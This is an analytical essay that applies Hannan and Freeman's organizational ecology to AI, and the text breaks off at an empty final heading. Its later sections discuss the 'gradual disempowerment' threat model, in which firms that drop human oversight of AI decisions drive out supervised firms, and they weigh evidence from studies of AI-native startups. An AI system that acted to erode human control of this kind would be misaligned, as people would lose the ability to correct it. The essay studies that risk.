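# Organizational ecology and selection among AI-powered firms and AI agents

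## Hannan and Freeman's case that selection outweighs adaptation

Organizational ecology is a branch of sociology that studies how organizations form, grow, change and die, and how these events shape the mix of organizations in a society. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman founded it with a 1977 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, "The Population Ecology of Organizations". They applied biologists' models of animal populations to firms, universities and other formal organizations. Their main claim was that the mix changes chiefly because some kinds of organization die out while people found others, and less because existing organizations change.

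Some writers on AI risk have since made similar claims, mostly without citing Hannan and Freeman. They expect competition to replace firms that keep humans in charge, and they expect AI agents (AI systems that pursue tasks over many steps with little human direction) to spread or disappear according to how well they compete. How much the older theory supports either claim depends on what Hannan and Freeman asserted and under which conditions.

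### The question and the rival answer

In 1959 the biologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked why there are so many kinds of animals. Hannan and Freeman asked the same question about organizations, and Haveman and David (2008), in *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, still treat it as the question that defines the field. Most organization theorists of the 1970s would have answered that organizations vary because they adapt to varied circumstances. Managers scan the environment for threats and opportunities, choose a strategy and adjust the organization's structure to fit. Hannan and Freeman agreed that managers do all this but doubted that it explained most of the variety. George (2002), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Hannan was puzzled about why so many organizations fail if they are so easy to reshape.

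An organizational form is a shared blueprint of goals, authority, technology and market. In one city, for example, each bakery might bake on the premises overnight, under an owner who is also the head baker, and sell over a counter to people who live nearby. The bakeries in the city that follow this blueprint make up a population. Hannan and Freeman define a population as "the form as it exists or is realized within a specified system", a definition reproduced in Managing Research Library's *populations of organizations*. The analyst sets the system's boundary, usually by geography, politics or market.

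Suppose twenty years later most of the city's bread comes from chain shops with a central factory. The old bakers may have turned their own businesses into chains. That would be adaptation, in which the make-up of the trade changes because existing members change themselves. Or the old bakeries may have closed one after another while newcomers opened chains, with no bakery changing how it operated. That would be selection, in which some members survive, grow or multiply more than others. A customer comparing the bread on sale at the two dates could not tell which had happened.

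Whether a change counts as adaptation or selection also depends on the unit of analysis. If all of a city's bakeries close and chains replace them, the city has adapted its bread supply. Hannan and Freeman acknowledged this ambiguity in a footnote and added that it disappears once the unit is fixed. Most researchers studied the single organization, but Hannan and Freeman argued for studying the population and asked whether its make-up changes because its members alter themselves or because other organizations replace them. George gives American examples of industries that adapted while their firms did not: Pan Am, TWA and Eastern disappeared from aviation, and in steel, Bethlehem and U.S. Steel lost out to mini-mills such as Nucor.

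### Eight constraints on change

Hannan and Freeman based their case for selection on structural inertia, the tendency of organizations to change their core features more slowly than their environments change. They listed eight sources of inertia, four inside the organization and four outside it.

Hannan and Freeman described four internal constraints on an organization's ability to adapt. The first is sunk costs, since investment in plant, equipment and specialized staff does not transfer easily to other tasks. The second is that decision-makers have poor information about what goes on inside their own organization. The third is internal politics, which Hannan and Freeman thought more important than the first two. A reorganization nearly always takes resources from one department and gives them to another, so some department will resist. This conflict starts immediately, before the organization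 as a whole sees any benefit, and leaders often drop the plan. The fourth is precedent. Once members agree on procedures and on who does what, the agreement becomes a norm. Opponents of change can then appeal to principle, and some options are never considered. Hannan and Freeman remarked that few research universities facing a fall in enrolment would seriously consider giving up teaching.

Outside the organization, laws and taxes make it hard to enter markets and sometimes to leave them, as when a government forbids a firm to abandon an activity. Information about the environment is most expensive when conditions are turbulent, which is when managers need it most. An organization that changes can also lose legitimacy. A state university that closed its undergraduate programmes, for example, would lose public support built up over decades. The eighth constraint is a problem of collective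 rationality. Even if a manager finds the best strategy for a single firm, it may not be profitable once all the firm's rivals adopt it.

Inertial pressures do not make change impossible. But the stronger they are, the less organizations can adapt to a shifting environment, and the larger the share of change in the mix of organizations that must come from deaths and foundings. Hannan and Freeman therefore offered selection as a supplement to the adaptation view and said that a full theory would need both.

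The list gives reasons to expect inertia but doesn't measure how strong each one is. AcaWiki's *The population ecology of organizations*, a short summary of the article, notes that the article contained no empirical evidence for the theory. The summary also points to a difficulty with the opening question, because in 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell started from the opposite observation, that organizations in the same field look strikingly alike. Both observations can hold if organizations resemble each other within a form and differ between forms, but this explanation depends heavily on where the analyst sets the boundaries of a form.

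### Inertia as a result of selection

Hannan and Freeman treated inertia as a premise in 1977, but in "Structural Inertia and Organizational Change" (1984) they derived it from selection.

Hannan and Freeman began with the idea that customers, investors, members and regulators want organizations to be reliable and accountable. A reliable organization can deliver a product or service of the same quality again and again, and people will often pay more for a dependable supplier than for one that is sometimes brilliant and sometimes late. An accountable organization can document how it used its resources and which rules and decisions led to an outcome. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) give the example of a medical care provider, which must be able to show that its doctors kept to accepted forms of treatment. Hannan and Freeman did not require organizations to "tell the truth" (quoted in van der Linden,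 1990, *Labour History and Organizational Ecology*), only that their accounts be consistent and show that proper procedures existed.

An organization can be reliable and accountable only if its structure stays much the same from day to day. Organizations reproduce their structure through standardized routines and through institutionalization, by which members come to take existing arrangements for granted. Hannan and Freeman thought it unlikely that members would instead decide afresh each day to recreate the structure. The same routines and expectations make the structure hard to change. So if organizations that lack reliability and accountability fail more often, the survivors will tend to be inert, whether or not anyone wanted inertia.

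The reversal made the theory easier to defend. A critic could attack the 1977 version by finding flexible organizations. Under the 1984 version, such organizations may well exist but are predicted to die sooner. But the argument now depends on a new assumption, that reliability and changeability are hard to combine. It would not apply to an organization that could rebuild its structure without any lapse in performance or record-keeping.

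Some organizations do seem to switch easily between activities. Labour unions, for example, prepare for a wave of strikes and then return to quiet bargaining over pay. In their 1989 book, Hannan and Freeman replied that such unions hold several sets of routines and move between them by fixed rules, and that both the routines and the rules are highly inert. This is plausible for unions, but it makes inertia harder to refute, since an observer could redescribe almost any recurrent flexibility as switching. Van der Linden complains that the book defines key concepts loosely, including "change of the environment", and the complaint is partly justified here.

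### Core features and the risk of changing them

The theory covers only changes to an organization's core features. *Cascading Organizational Change* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2003) restates the four that counted as the core in 1984: the organization's mission; its form of authority and its exchange with its members; the basic technology that turns inputs into outputs; and its general marketing strategy. Everything else is peripheral, including the number of levels in the hierarchy. A bakery that adds a rye loaf or opens an hour earlier has changed its periphery, while one that shuts its ovens and sells factory bread has changed its core technology. Because the core features also define an organization's form, the second bakery has gone a long way towards becoming a different kind of organization.

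Inertia is also relative to how fast the environment changes. A firm that needs three years to reorganize is inert in a market that turns over every year, but quick enough in one that shifts once in a generation. A firm can therefore become inert without changing at all, if its environment speeds up. Hannan and Freeman thought the worst-placed organizations were those that restructure repeatedly and find each time that conditions have already changed. They had also argued in 1977 that an organization that keeps itself ready for change performs worse while conditions are stable. Whether flexible forms survive therefore depends on the environment and the competition.

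Hannan and Freeman argued that changing an organization's core is dangerous even when the change is the right one. They drew on the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who had argued in 1965 that new organizations fail more often than old ones, a pattern he called the "liability of newness". In a new organization, nobody can learn a job from the person who held it before, and working out who does what takes time and causes conflict. The staff are strangers with little reason yet to trust each other, and customers still have ties to older suppliers. A change to the core brings back many of these problems, because people have unfamiliar roles, the old routines no longer apply, and clients are unsure what they are dealing with. In their 1984 article, Hannan and Freeman therefore treat such a change as resetting the organization's clock. An eighty-year-old firm then faces roughly the same risk of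 failure as a new one, and the risk falls again only if the firm survives long enough to settle into its new structure. This argument depends on newness itself being dangerous, but later researchers attributed much of the apparent danger to the small size of most new firms.

Hannan, Pólos and Carroll described a more detailed mechanism in 2003 and gave up part of the original scheme. They wrote that restricting the theory to a fixed list of four core features "now seems unfounded", and proposed to judge a change by how many further changes it sets off. When one unit of an organization alters its formal rules, existing practices in the units below it may break the new rules. Those units adjust, and their adjustments put other units in breach. General Motors went through such a cascade after it adopted a decentralized structure in 1920. Alfred Sloan, who later ran the company, recalled that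 no one could deduce from the plan what would stay with the divisions and what headquarters would coordinate. Changes to product policy, coordination and finance followed one by one.

While units reorganize they miss opportunities, and missed opportunities drain the resources that keep an organization alive. In simplified form, let D be the total time that all units together spend reorganizing, λ the rate at which opportunities reach a unit, p the chance that a unit misses one in ordinary times, and q the higher chance that it misses one while reorganizing. The expected number of extra missed opportunities is then

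λ × (q − p) × D.

In a hypothetical firm where ten departments each spend three months reorganizing, D is 30 department-months. If each department meets two opportunities a month and reorganizing raises its chance of missing one from 0.2 to 0.5, the firm misses 18 more opportunities than it otherwise would. D grows with the organization's intricacy (how densely its units depend on each other) and its viscosity (how long a typical unit takes to adjust). The same reform is therefore more dangerous in an organization whose units are more interdependent.

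### The 1989 book and the theorem on inertia

In *Organizational Ecology* (1989), Hannan and Freeman combined the two articles into a full research programme. They added chapters on how to define the boundaries of forms, on the niche (the range of conditions and resources in which a form can sustain itself) and on population growth, as well as statistical methods and tests on American labour unions, semiconductor firms and San Francisco newspapers. According to Van der Linden, they included unions because they needed to compare capitalist firms with organizations that do not seek profit. Hannan and Freeman hold that biological models suit organizations that are "subject to strong inertial pressures and face changeable, uncertain environments", and the argument is much less useful where either condition fails.

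In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004) formally proved the 1984 claim. Their main theorem is that the median level of inertia in a closed population rises over time. This can happen without any organization becoming more rigid. For example, if nine firms are ranked by inertia from 1 to 9, the median is 5. If the two least inert firms reorganize and fail, the other seven, unchanged, have a median of 6.

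The effect is stronger where managers have less foresight about what a change will involve. In an intricate organization, or an opaque one where nobody can see how the units connect, managers underestimate how long the cascade will last and begin reorganizations they would have avoided with a better forecast. Inert organizations begin fewer of these. When managers have good foresight, the penalty on changeable organizations shrinks because they avoid the worst mistakes. The theorem uses a logic that treats causal claims as rules with exceptions, so it describes what normally happens. It also assumes a closed population, whereas in a real industry a steady inflow of flexible new firms could keep the median from rising.

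### What Hannan and Freeman did not claim

Hannan and Freeman did not claim that firms never change, or that change always harms them. Haveman and David separate the process effect of a change, which is the disruption that any reorganization causes, from its content effect, which is the resulting better or worse fit with the environment. The process effect is always harmful, but the content effect can be good, and may outweigh the disruption after a drastic shift in the environment. Ecologists object to judging change by famous turnarounds. George cites Hannan and Glenn Carroll's point that an analyst who studies only firms that changed and prospered misses those that tried the same thing and died.

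Van der Linden raises a different worry, that attention to totals makes an organization's fate seem fixed by its environment. That environment is itself the product of past choices by people and other organizations, and constraints shape strategic decisions without eliminating them. This objection weakens predictions about particular firms, but it does less damage to claims about populations. A comparison with life insurance, which van der Linden quotes from the physicist David Bohm, suggests why. An insurer can forecast how many of its policyholders will die, although each death has its own cause.

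Hannan and Freeman did not claim that the surviving organizations are the best ones for their customers or for society. They called it "unwise to assume" that selection among organizations strongly favours efficiency. In their view, organizations survive by being dependable and keeping their records in order, and a wasteful or harmful organization can do both. They did see a social benefit in variety. According to the reading notes *Hannan & Freeman* (2016), the book argues that having different forms of organization is valuable to a society when the future is uncertain, because a form that suits the new conditions may already exist and people need only move resources into it. Selection that leaves only one form removes this benefit, however well that form suits current conditions.

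## How populations of organizations grow and decline, and how the theory has been tested

Hannan and Freeman's argument about inertia isn't enough to predict when newcomers will replace older organizations. To address this, in 1977 they borrowed an equation from biology that describes two species competing for the same food.

### When one form drives out another

In a city where chain shops compete with old bakeries, let N1 be the number of bakeries and N2 the number of chain shops. The number of bakeries then changes at the rate

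dN1/dt = r1 × N1 × (K1 − N1 − a12 × N2) / K1.

r1 is the rate at which bakeries would multiply if the city had very few shops of either kind. K1 is their carrying capacity, the largest number of bakeries the city can sustain when there are no chain shops. The competition coefficient a12 measures how much room in the market each chain shop takes up, counted in bakeries. If a12 is 2, each chain shop takes up as much room as two bakeries. A matching equation with r2, K2 and a21 describes the chain shops.

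Without chains, the number of bakeries grows fast at first, slows as the city fills up and levels off at K1. Chain shops lower the number of bakeries the city can sustain. Suppose the two forms live on exactly the same customers and each chain shop takes as much trade as two bakeries, so that a12 is 2 and a21 is 0.5. If the city could sustain either 100 bakeries or 60 chain shops, the chains would drive out the bakeries, because 60 chain shops take as much trade as 120 bakeries. If it could sustain only 40 chain shops, the bakeries would drive out the chains. In general, when two forms live on the same resources, the second drives out the first if a12 × K2 is greater than K1. The growth rates r1 and r2 affect how long this takes but not which form survives.

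Two forms can coexist if their resources differ enough. Suppose the city could again sustain 60 chain shops, but many bakery customers would never buy from a chain, so a12 is only 1. The city then settles at 80 bakeries and 20 chain shops. Geroski (2000), in *Exploring the Niche Overlaps Between Organizational Ecology and Industrial Economics*, argues that the extreme version of the principle, in which two populations can never share a niche, is implausible. A weaker population can often survive by specializing in resources the stronger one uses little. He also points out that firms in the same trade may not compete for the same resources, and suggests that Amazon and Walmart probably belong to different populations although both are retailers. The equation's accuracy therefore depends on how well the analyst estimates the overlap, which is hard to do before the outcome of the competition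 is known.

Whether specialists or generalists do better depends on how conditions vary. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) gives predictions for environments whose swings are large compared with what an organization can tolerate. If conditions shift often and briefly, specialists die less often because they can survive a short bad spell. If conditions shift rarely and for long periods, specialists still do better when the variation is small, but generalists do better when it is large. Freeman and Hannan tested this in 1983 on restaurants in 18 Californian cities, counting those with a short menu of one type of food as specialists. According to AcaWiki's *Niche width and the dynamics of organizational populations*, the results strongly supported the prediction for long shifts and weakly supported the one for short shifts.

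Specialists can also benefit from the success of large generalists. The sociologist Glenn Carroll argued in 1985 that when a few big firms dominate the centre of a market, they leave room at its edges for small specialists, as Singh and Lumsden recount. A concentrated mass market can therefore coexist with variety elsewhere.

### Density dependence

In the competition equation, each additional bakery hurts the others. When a form is new, however, each additional organization may at first help the others. Density dependence is the effect of the number of organizations in a population on founding and death rates. Ecologists expect this effect to change direction as the population grows.

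While a form is rare, its founders have to justify the design of the organization as well as its purpose. Each further example makes the form more familiar, until people take it for granted and founders no longer need to explain it. This is legitimation. Once the form is common, competition matters more. Customers, staff and capital become scarce, investors hesitate to back another entrant, and existing organizations may try to keep newcomers out. The founding rate should therefore rise and then fall as the number of organizations, N, increases. Hannan and Freeman made it proportional to

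N^a × exp(g × N²),

where a is positive, g is negative, and exp(x) stands for the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The first factor represents legitimation and grows with N. The second represents competition. It is close to 1 while N is small and shrinks rapidly once N is large.

The founding rate peaks where N equals the square root of −a/(2g). If a = 0.5 and g = −0.0001, the peak is at the square root of 2,500, or 50 organizations. The rate there is about 1.8 times the rate with 10 organizations. It falls to two-thirds of its peak with 100 organizations and to less than a quarter with 150.

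Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, tested the formula on 479 foundings of national labour unions in the United States between 1836 and 1985. They related the time between successive foundings to the number of unions existing at the time. Their estimates, a = 0.423 and g = −0.000021, put the peak at about 100 unions, where the founding rate was roughly twice as high as with 10. When the number of unions reached its maximum of 211 in 1954, the rate had fallen to about its level with 20 unions. The pattern held when they allowed for immigration, wages, business failures and other economic conditions.

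Density dependence may also explain why the number of unions stayed within a fairly narrow range from 1910 to 1985, even though union membership grew explosively and the law and the economy changed greatly. But in the model, every organization counts equally, whatever its size. One union in the data, for skilled printers of currency and stock certificates, never had more than 300 members but counts as much as a union with a million.

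Hannan and Freeman also looked for competition between two forms of union. Craft unions organize a single occupation, while industrial unions organize all the production workers at a workplace. When there were 50 industrial unions, workers founded craft unions at less than a third of the rate expected if there were none. The number of craft unions had no measurable effect on the founding of industrial unions. One form can thus hold back another without being held back itself. The competition equation allows for this by having separate coefficients, a12 and a21. The evidence here is fragile, however, because the number of industrial unions surged only once, in the 1930s, and Hannan and Freeman acknowledged that their data could not separate the effect of this surge from that of other changes in the same period.

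Singh and Lumsden judged the evidence for a rise and fall in foundings to be strong. It is less certain that legitimation explains the rise, because the union study did not measure legitimation directly and used the number of unions as a stand-in. Existing unions also train people who can found new ones, and a burst of foundings may encourage imitators. Either process could make foundings rise with the number of unions even if nobody's view of unions had changed.

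### Where new forms come from

The founding formula cannot account for the first organization of any form, because it gives a founding rate of zero when N is zero. Hannan and Freeman limited their study to foundings within an existing population. They started in 1836, when workers founded the first three national unions, and said it was not obvious when the country had first become able to produce a national union.

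Critics of the theory object that selection can explain how an environment weeds out organizational forms, but not where new forms come from. This is a serious objection because the theory was meant to explain why organizations vary. Ruef (2000), in *The Emergence of Organizational Forms*, conceded that ecologists had gathered plenty of evidence on how people start organizations of existing forms but had not explicitly modelled how new forms arise.

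He replied by extending density dependence from organizations to forms. He studied 48 forms in American health care between 1965 and 1994, including blood banks, birthing centres and community health centres. He found that a new form was more likely to appear when many organizations of similar forms already existed, because related forms make a new one easier to understand and accept. But where there were already very many similar organizations, new forms seldom appeared.

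Kidney dialysis shows how a new organizational form can split off from an older one. In the 1960s, American hospitals increasingly offered dialysis within their own departments. Independent dialysis centres became a separate form after Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, extended its coverage to the treatment in 1972. Hospitals had adapted first and so created the variety on which selection could later act. American trauma centres, by contrast, remained parts of hospitals, even though there were more than 600 of them by the early 1990s and Europe had independent accident hospitals.

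Ruef's reply fills only part of the gap, because his model estimates when a field is likely to produce another form but cannot predict the form's blueprint. He also included a form only if at least ten texts in the medical literature mentioned it, so his data probably omit forms that people tried and soon abandoned. The study is therefore better evidence of which new forms became established than of how many forms people tried.

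### Tests of structural inertia

The population models work best if organizations rarely move from one form to another. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, tested this assumption on 136 American airlines between 1962 and 1985. The airlines' environment changed abruptly in October 1978, when the US government abolished its controls on entry, exit and prices. The study recorded a change to an airline's core features whenever the airline widened or narrowed its range of traffic (passengers, mail, parcels and cargo) or moved into or out of other businesses.

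Deregulation did not make such changes more likely, and three of the four kinds became less likely. After Kelly and Amburgey allowed for each airline's earlier changes, the decline remained clear for moves into and out of other businesses. They treated this as evidence against the theory, arguing that organizations should change more when their environment does. But one would also expect inert organizations not to respond to a major upheaval. The airlines also changed in ways the study did not count, introducing frequent-flyer programmes, complicated fares and hub-and-spoke routes after deregulation.

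Kelly and Amburgey found no significant link between the number of core changes an airline had made and its risk of failure. This result is a clearer problem for Hannan and Freeman's claim that changing its core raises an organization's risk of failure back toward that of a new organization. But the test was not very sensitive, because the data contained only 62 failures and most kinds of change were rare. It also counted all of an airline's past changes together, so it could not show whether the risk rose just after a change and then faded.

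Earlier studies, which Kelly and Amburgey summarize, had produced mixed results. Two of four kinds of core change raised the risk of failure among voluntary organizations, as did three of eight among Californian savings and loan associations. With the four kinds from the airline study included, core change clearly raised the risk in 5 of 16 cases. This tally is crude because the studies differ in size and method, but it suggests that the danger depends on what an organization changes.

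Kelly and Amburgey also found that airlines tended to repeat the kinds of change they had made before. They called this momentum and suggested that an organization may develop routines for change itself. An airline that has often bought other businesses may find the next purchase easy, and so look flexible to an outsider, while remaining poor at unfamiliar kinds of change.

### Age and the kind of change

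Hannan and Freeman expected organizations to become more inert as they age, but the evidence for this also differs between populations. Older airlines were less likely than young ones to make two of the four kinds of core change. But in studies of voluntary organizations and day-care centres in Toronto, older organizations were more likely to change. Kelly and Amburgey note that both kinds of organization were fairly new, so even the oldest may not have been old enough to show the effect.

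Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos (2015), in *Age-Related Structural Inertia*, measured how fast firms change instead of how often. They analysed 440 yearly observations of 61 biotechnology firms from the late 1980s and early 1990s. For each patent, they listed which of 2,458 technical categories its citations fell into, then calculated how far each firm's patents as a whole moved each year. An earlier study of the same data had found that older firms took out more patents but stayed closer to their previous work.

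The firms moved more slowly as they aged. Le Mens and colleagues' estimates imply that a firm's yearly movement fell by about 3.3 categories between its fifth and tenth years. That figure is based on changes within the same firms over time, so it would also include the effect of anything that slowed the whole industry in those years. Their alternative estimate removes differences between calendar years and gives a fall of about 1.1. The measure also tends to shrink as a firm accumulates patents, because it averages over old and new patents. The researchers controlled for the number of patents and found the same pattern with other measures of speed. They described the analysis as a proof of concept because it assumes that patents reflect a firm's structure and that biotechnology firms always change as fast as they can.

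If old firms are generally slow, young firms should dominate new technologies. In *Why Don't Old Firms Do New Things?*, Crouzet, He and colleagues (2025) tested this using a list of 10,876 twentieth-century inventions from Wikipedia. They used a language model to judge whether the company that most successfully commercialized each invention was less than ten years old. Old firms accounted for a large share of the successes, roughly comparable to their share of employment, about 80 per cent. DuPont, for example, was more than a century old when it commercialized nylon. But new firms led in cars, aircraft, semiconductors and software, and General Electric repeatedly tried to enter software with little success.

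Crouzet and colleagues explain the difference by how people have to work. In their model, an old firm has accumulated rules that suit its existing business. When it starts a new line of business, managers must spend time justifying every departure from those rules. The new line therefore operates at only a fraction of its potential,

1 − γ × Δ,

where Δ is the difference in working style between the two lines of business and γ is larger the more rules the firm has. If Δ is close to zero, an old firm loses almost nothing by being old. Employee reviews fit this picture, since complaints about rules and pointless meetings become more common with a firm's age. Crouzet and colleagues do not cite Hannan and Freeman, but their accumulated rules closely resemble the routines and precedents that figure in the theory of inertia.

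To test the model, they scored occupations on 16 traits, such as attention to detail, adaptability and innovation. They then compared the text of new patents with job descriptions to predict which occupations would grow in an industry and, from that, how much the industry's working style would shift over the next five years. The data cover 2003 to 2019.

An industry whose predicted shift was one standard deviation larger attracted about 39 per cent more venture capital. Among publicly traded companies, the same increase widened the gap in five-year sales growth between a 5-year-old and a 50-year-old firm by about 4.6 percentage points, and the gap in employment growth by about 4.1 points. In census data, which also cover small firms, it added about 3.5 points to five-year employment growth in firms aged one to five, but only about 1.1 points in firms aged 16 to 20. These effects are modest,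 given that with an average shift the 50-year-old company's sales already grew about 25 points less than the 5-year-old's.

The number of patents in an industry did not significantly widen the gap between young and old firms on any of these measures. Industries with more breakthrough patents, meaning patents that differ from earlier ones and that many later ones resemble, did attract more venture investment, so Crouzet and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that the volume of new technology has no effect on it. The predicted shift in working style still mattered after they controlled for breakthrough patents.

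Structural inertia is therefore real, but it puts old firms at a particular disadvantage when a technology conflicts with the way they already work. They can often adopt other technologies without much trouble. A forecast that new firms will replace old ones needs evidence of such a conflict, not just evidence that the technology is new. None of these studies tests Hannan and Freeman's larger claim, that selection outweighs adaptation. To test it, researchers would have to measure how much of the change in an industry comes from foundings and failures and how much comes from surviving firms altering themselves.

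## Competition between firms as a route to gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step, without a sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) base much of their economic argument on competition between firms. They expect firms that keep people in charge to lose ground to firms that do not. New firms could replace old ones, or existing firms could change, and which of these happens affects what anyone could do about it.

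### The economic argument

People steer firms deliberately when they strike, boycott or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think that firms' need for human workers and customers, though less visible, does more to make economies serve people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP and payments for labour about 60 per cent. A coffee company doesn't have to care about its customers to serve them well, because they have money to spend, and most of them have it because some employer needs their work.

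AI could end this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over the complex tasks too. A human expert needs years of training, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employing people also brings taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. Once firms expect to automate a job, they stop training people for it, which makes people even less competitive.

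Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than humans about investment and supply chains. A firm that insists on close human oversight would give up some of this advantage and might eventually be unable to compete. They argue that decision-makers in general face the same pressure, and that those who resist it "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

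As wages shrink, households have less to spend and firms have less reason to serve them. In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but no longer direct the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

The weakest step in the argument concerns oversight. A person who checks decisions slows a firm down but also catches mistakes, and some customers will pay for that. If Hannan and Freeman are right that selection favours accountable organizations, a firm whose decisions nobody can explain might also be more likely to fail. The market might still reward such a firm if, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, firms keep the gains from automation while other people bear much of the risk of a catastrophe. Oversight that prevents rare disasters would then look like pure cost to the firm that pays for it.

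In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms without human oversight will drive out firms that keep it. In Hannan and Freeman's theory, this is competition between two organizational forms, because authority structure is one of the core features that define a form. The January 2025 version of the paper does not cite Hannan and Freeman, and no later author appears to have linked their theory to gradual disempowerment.

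### Handing over control and being replaced

Kulveit and colleagues conflate adaptation and selection. Existing firms may adapt by handing control to AI because they feel pressure to keep up. Selection occurs if firms that keep people in charge shrink and close while others grow.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that supervised firms hold half of all capital. If unsupervised firms grow 10 per cent faster each year and no firm ever changes its policy, the supervised share falls to about 28 per cent after ten years. If both kinds grow equally fast but a tenth of the supervised firms become unsupervised each year, the share falls to about 17 per cent, although no firm has lost any business to another. If both processes happen together, it falls to about 9 per cent.

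An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 separates the two. Give each unit of capital a value z, which is 1 if a supervised firm holds it and 0 otherwise, and let w be the factor by which that capital grows in a year. Then

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz),

where w̄ is average growth and Δz̄ is the change in the supervised share. The covariance measures whether supervised capital grows faster or slower than the rest, so it captures selection. The last term is the average change in z within firms, weighted by growth, and captures adaptation. In the first year of the growth example, the covariance is −0.025 and the last term is zero. Dividing by average growth of 1.05 gives a fall of 2.4 percentage points. In the switching example the covariance is zero and the last term is −0.05, so the share falls by 5 points.

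*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies a version of this equation to firms that employ both people and AI agents. The first term still compares firms with each other, but the second measures selection among the members of each firm, with separate parts for people and AI agents. As with the city's bakeries, whether a change counts as selection or adaptation depends on the unit of analysis. If an AI-run purchasing team wins budget from a human-run one in the same company, Harré's version would count this as selection inside the firm, while the equation above counts it as adaptation by the firm.

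Keeping people in charge requires a different remedy for each process. If control shifts because managers hand it over, they can refuse to do so or take it back. But if it shifts because competition favors firms that have handed it over, a manager who refuses only causes their own firm to shrink.

### Evidence from firms

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition works mainly by driving out firms or by improving the ones that survive. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued in the 1950s that competition drives out firms that fail to maximize profits, so the survivors behave as if they were maximizing. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (2026) tested this on American car dealers and found that dealers facing more competition chose better contracts. The result was nearly the same among dealers that stayed in business throughout, so competition had worked mainly by improving the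 survivors. But choosing a better contract is a much smaller change than handing authority to AI, so inertia may matter more for oversight than it did for the dealers.

Existing firms have also changed their hiring quickly in response to AI. *Skill Deprioritization* compared the skills companies sought in new staff in the year before and the year after the arrival of generative AI. Demand fell for skills in monitoring, dividing up tasks and handling exceptions, and it fell further after the release of GPT-4. Demand for people who allocate work and resolve conflicts held up better. Monitoring is part of human oversight, so these changes are some evidence that firms are adapting in the direction Kulveit and colleagues expect, though hiring plans do not show who makes the final decisions.

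There is more evidence on new firms. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, ranked American industries by how much of each industry's work people were already doing with the AI system Claude. After the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, startup formation rose 20 per cent in the more exposed industries relative to the less exposed ones. Some of the new firms used AI to do familiar work more cheaply, and a growing share sold products that depend on AI. Startups in the more exposed industries had about 25 per cent fewer employees each, but there were so many more of them that total employment in new firms rose by 7 per cent.

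Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared startups built around AI capabilities from their founding with other startups of the same age and industry. The AI-native firms were 25 per cent smaller, and their shares of managers and of entry-level staff were each about 15 per cent lower. Investors valued them about as highly, so their valuation per employee was higher.

These studies show that new kinds of firms are entering the market, which selection requires, but not that they are driving out older firms. Many of the new firms sell things that nobody sold before, and Kim and Koning compared startups only with other startups. Neither study measures human control. A company with few managers may have a founder who reads every important decision, while a large bureaucracy may approve whatever its software recommends. The supervised share in the example above can't be estimated for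 real firms until someone measures how often people can and do overrule AI systems.

### Gradual and sudden replacement

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), economists and AI researchers at Google DeepMind, model how firms of people, firms of AI agents and mixed firms would compete. They distinguish competence, which is skill at tasks, from coordination, which determines how well output holds up as a firm adds members.

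In the main example from Imas and colleagues, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores 1 at coding and 9 at writing. A firm needs both skills and is limited by the weaker one, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores on the two tasks. A coder alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on both tasks and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 4 on both tasks has a competence of 4, which is higher than either person's but lower than the team's. Imas and colleagues call the team's advantage mosaic intelligence. Copies of one AI model cannot get it by working together, because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses.

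How people lose their jobs in the model depends on whether they work alongside AI or in separate firms. Let A(h) be a firm's highest possible output per member when a share h of its members are human. If mixing people and AI brings extra output, the curve of A bulges upward, and mixed firms form and replace people gradually as AI improves. In one run, a mixed firm steadily cut its human specialists from 4.58 to none (the model allows fractions) as the AI's score on both tasks rose from 3 to about 3.3.

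If mixing brings a loss, people and AI work in separate firms. When AI-only firms are already active, human-only firms survive as long as

A(1)/wage > A(0)/cost of computing,

where the wage is the lowest that people will accept. Once the inequality reverses, they all go. In another run, the AI scored 4 on both tasks throughout and only its coordination improved. All twelve specialists kept their jobs until coordination reached about 0.85, and then all twelve lost them. Employment figures would have given no warning.

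In this model, the gradual path is adaptation and the sudden one is selection. The match is looser in practice, since a firm can also change abruptly from within. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models a firm that assigns each task to a person or an AI, whichever costs less after allowing for risk. Costs may drift for years without effect until the other option becomes cheaper, and the firm then reorganizes at once.

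Imas and colleagues stress that their results are not forecasts. Their evidence suggests that AI agents still coordinate poorly. They cite estimates in which a team's output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the team raises output by only about 40 to 60 per cent. If the power were above 1, a single AI firm in their model would supply nearly all of a very large market. They see the clearest early case of replacement on freelance platforms, where jobs and earnings fell after generative AI arrived. Freelancers are in effect one-person firms, with no colleagues to make up for a weak skill.

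Employment is also an imperfect guide to influence, because people who work alongside AI may keep their jobs but lose control over what their firm does. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents acting alone. If the people in those teams let the AI shape their judgements, their teams could win business with work that reflects human values less and less.

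### Whether inertia would slow the process

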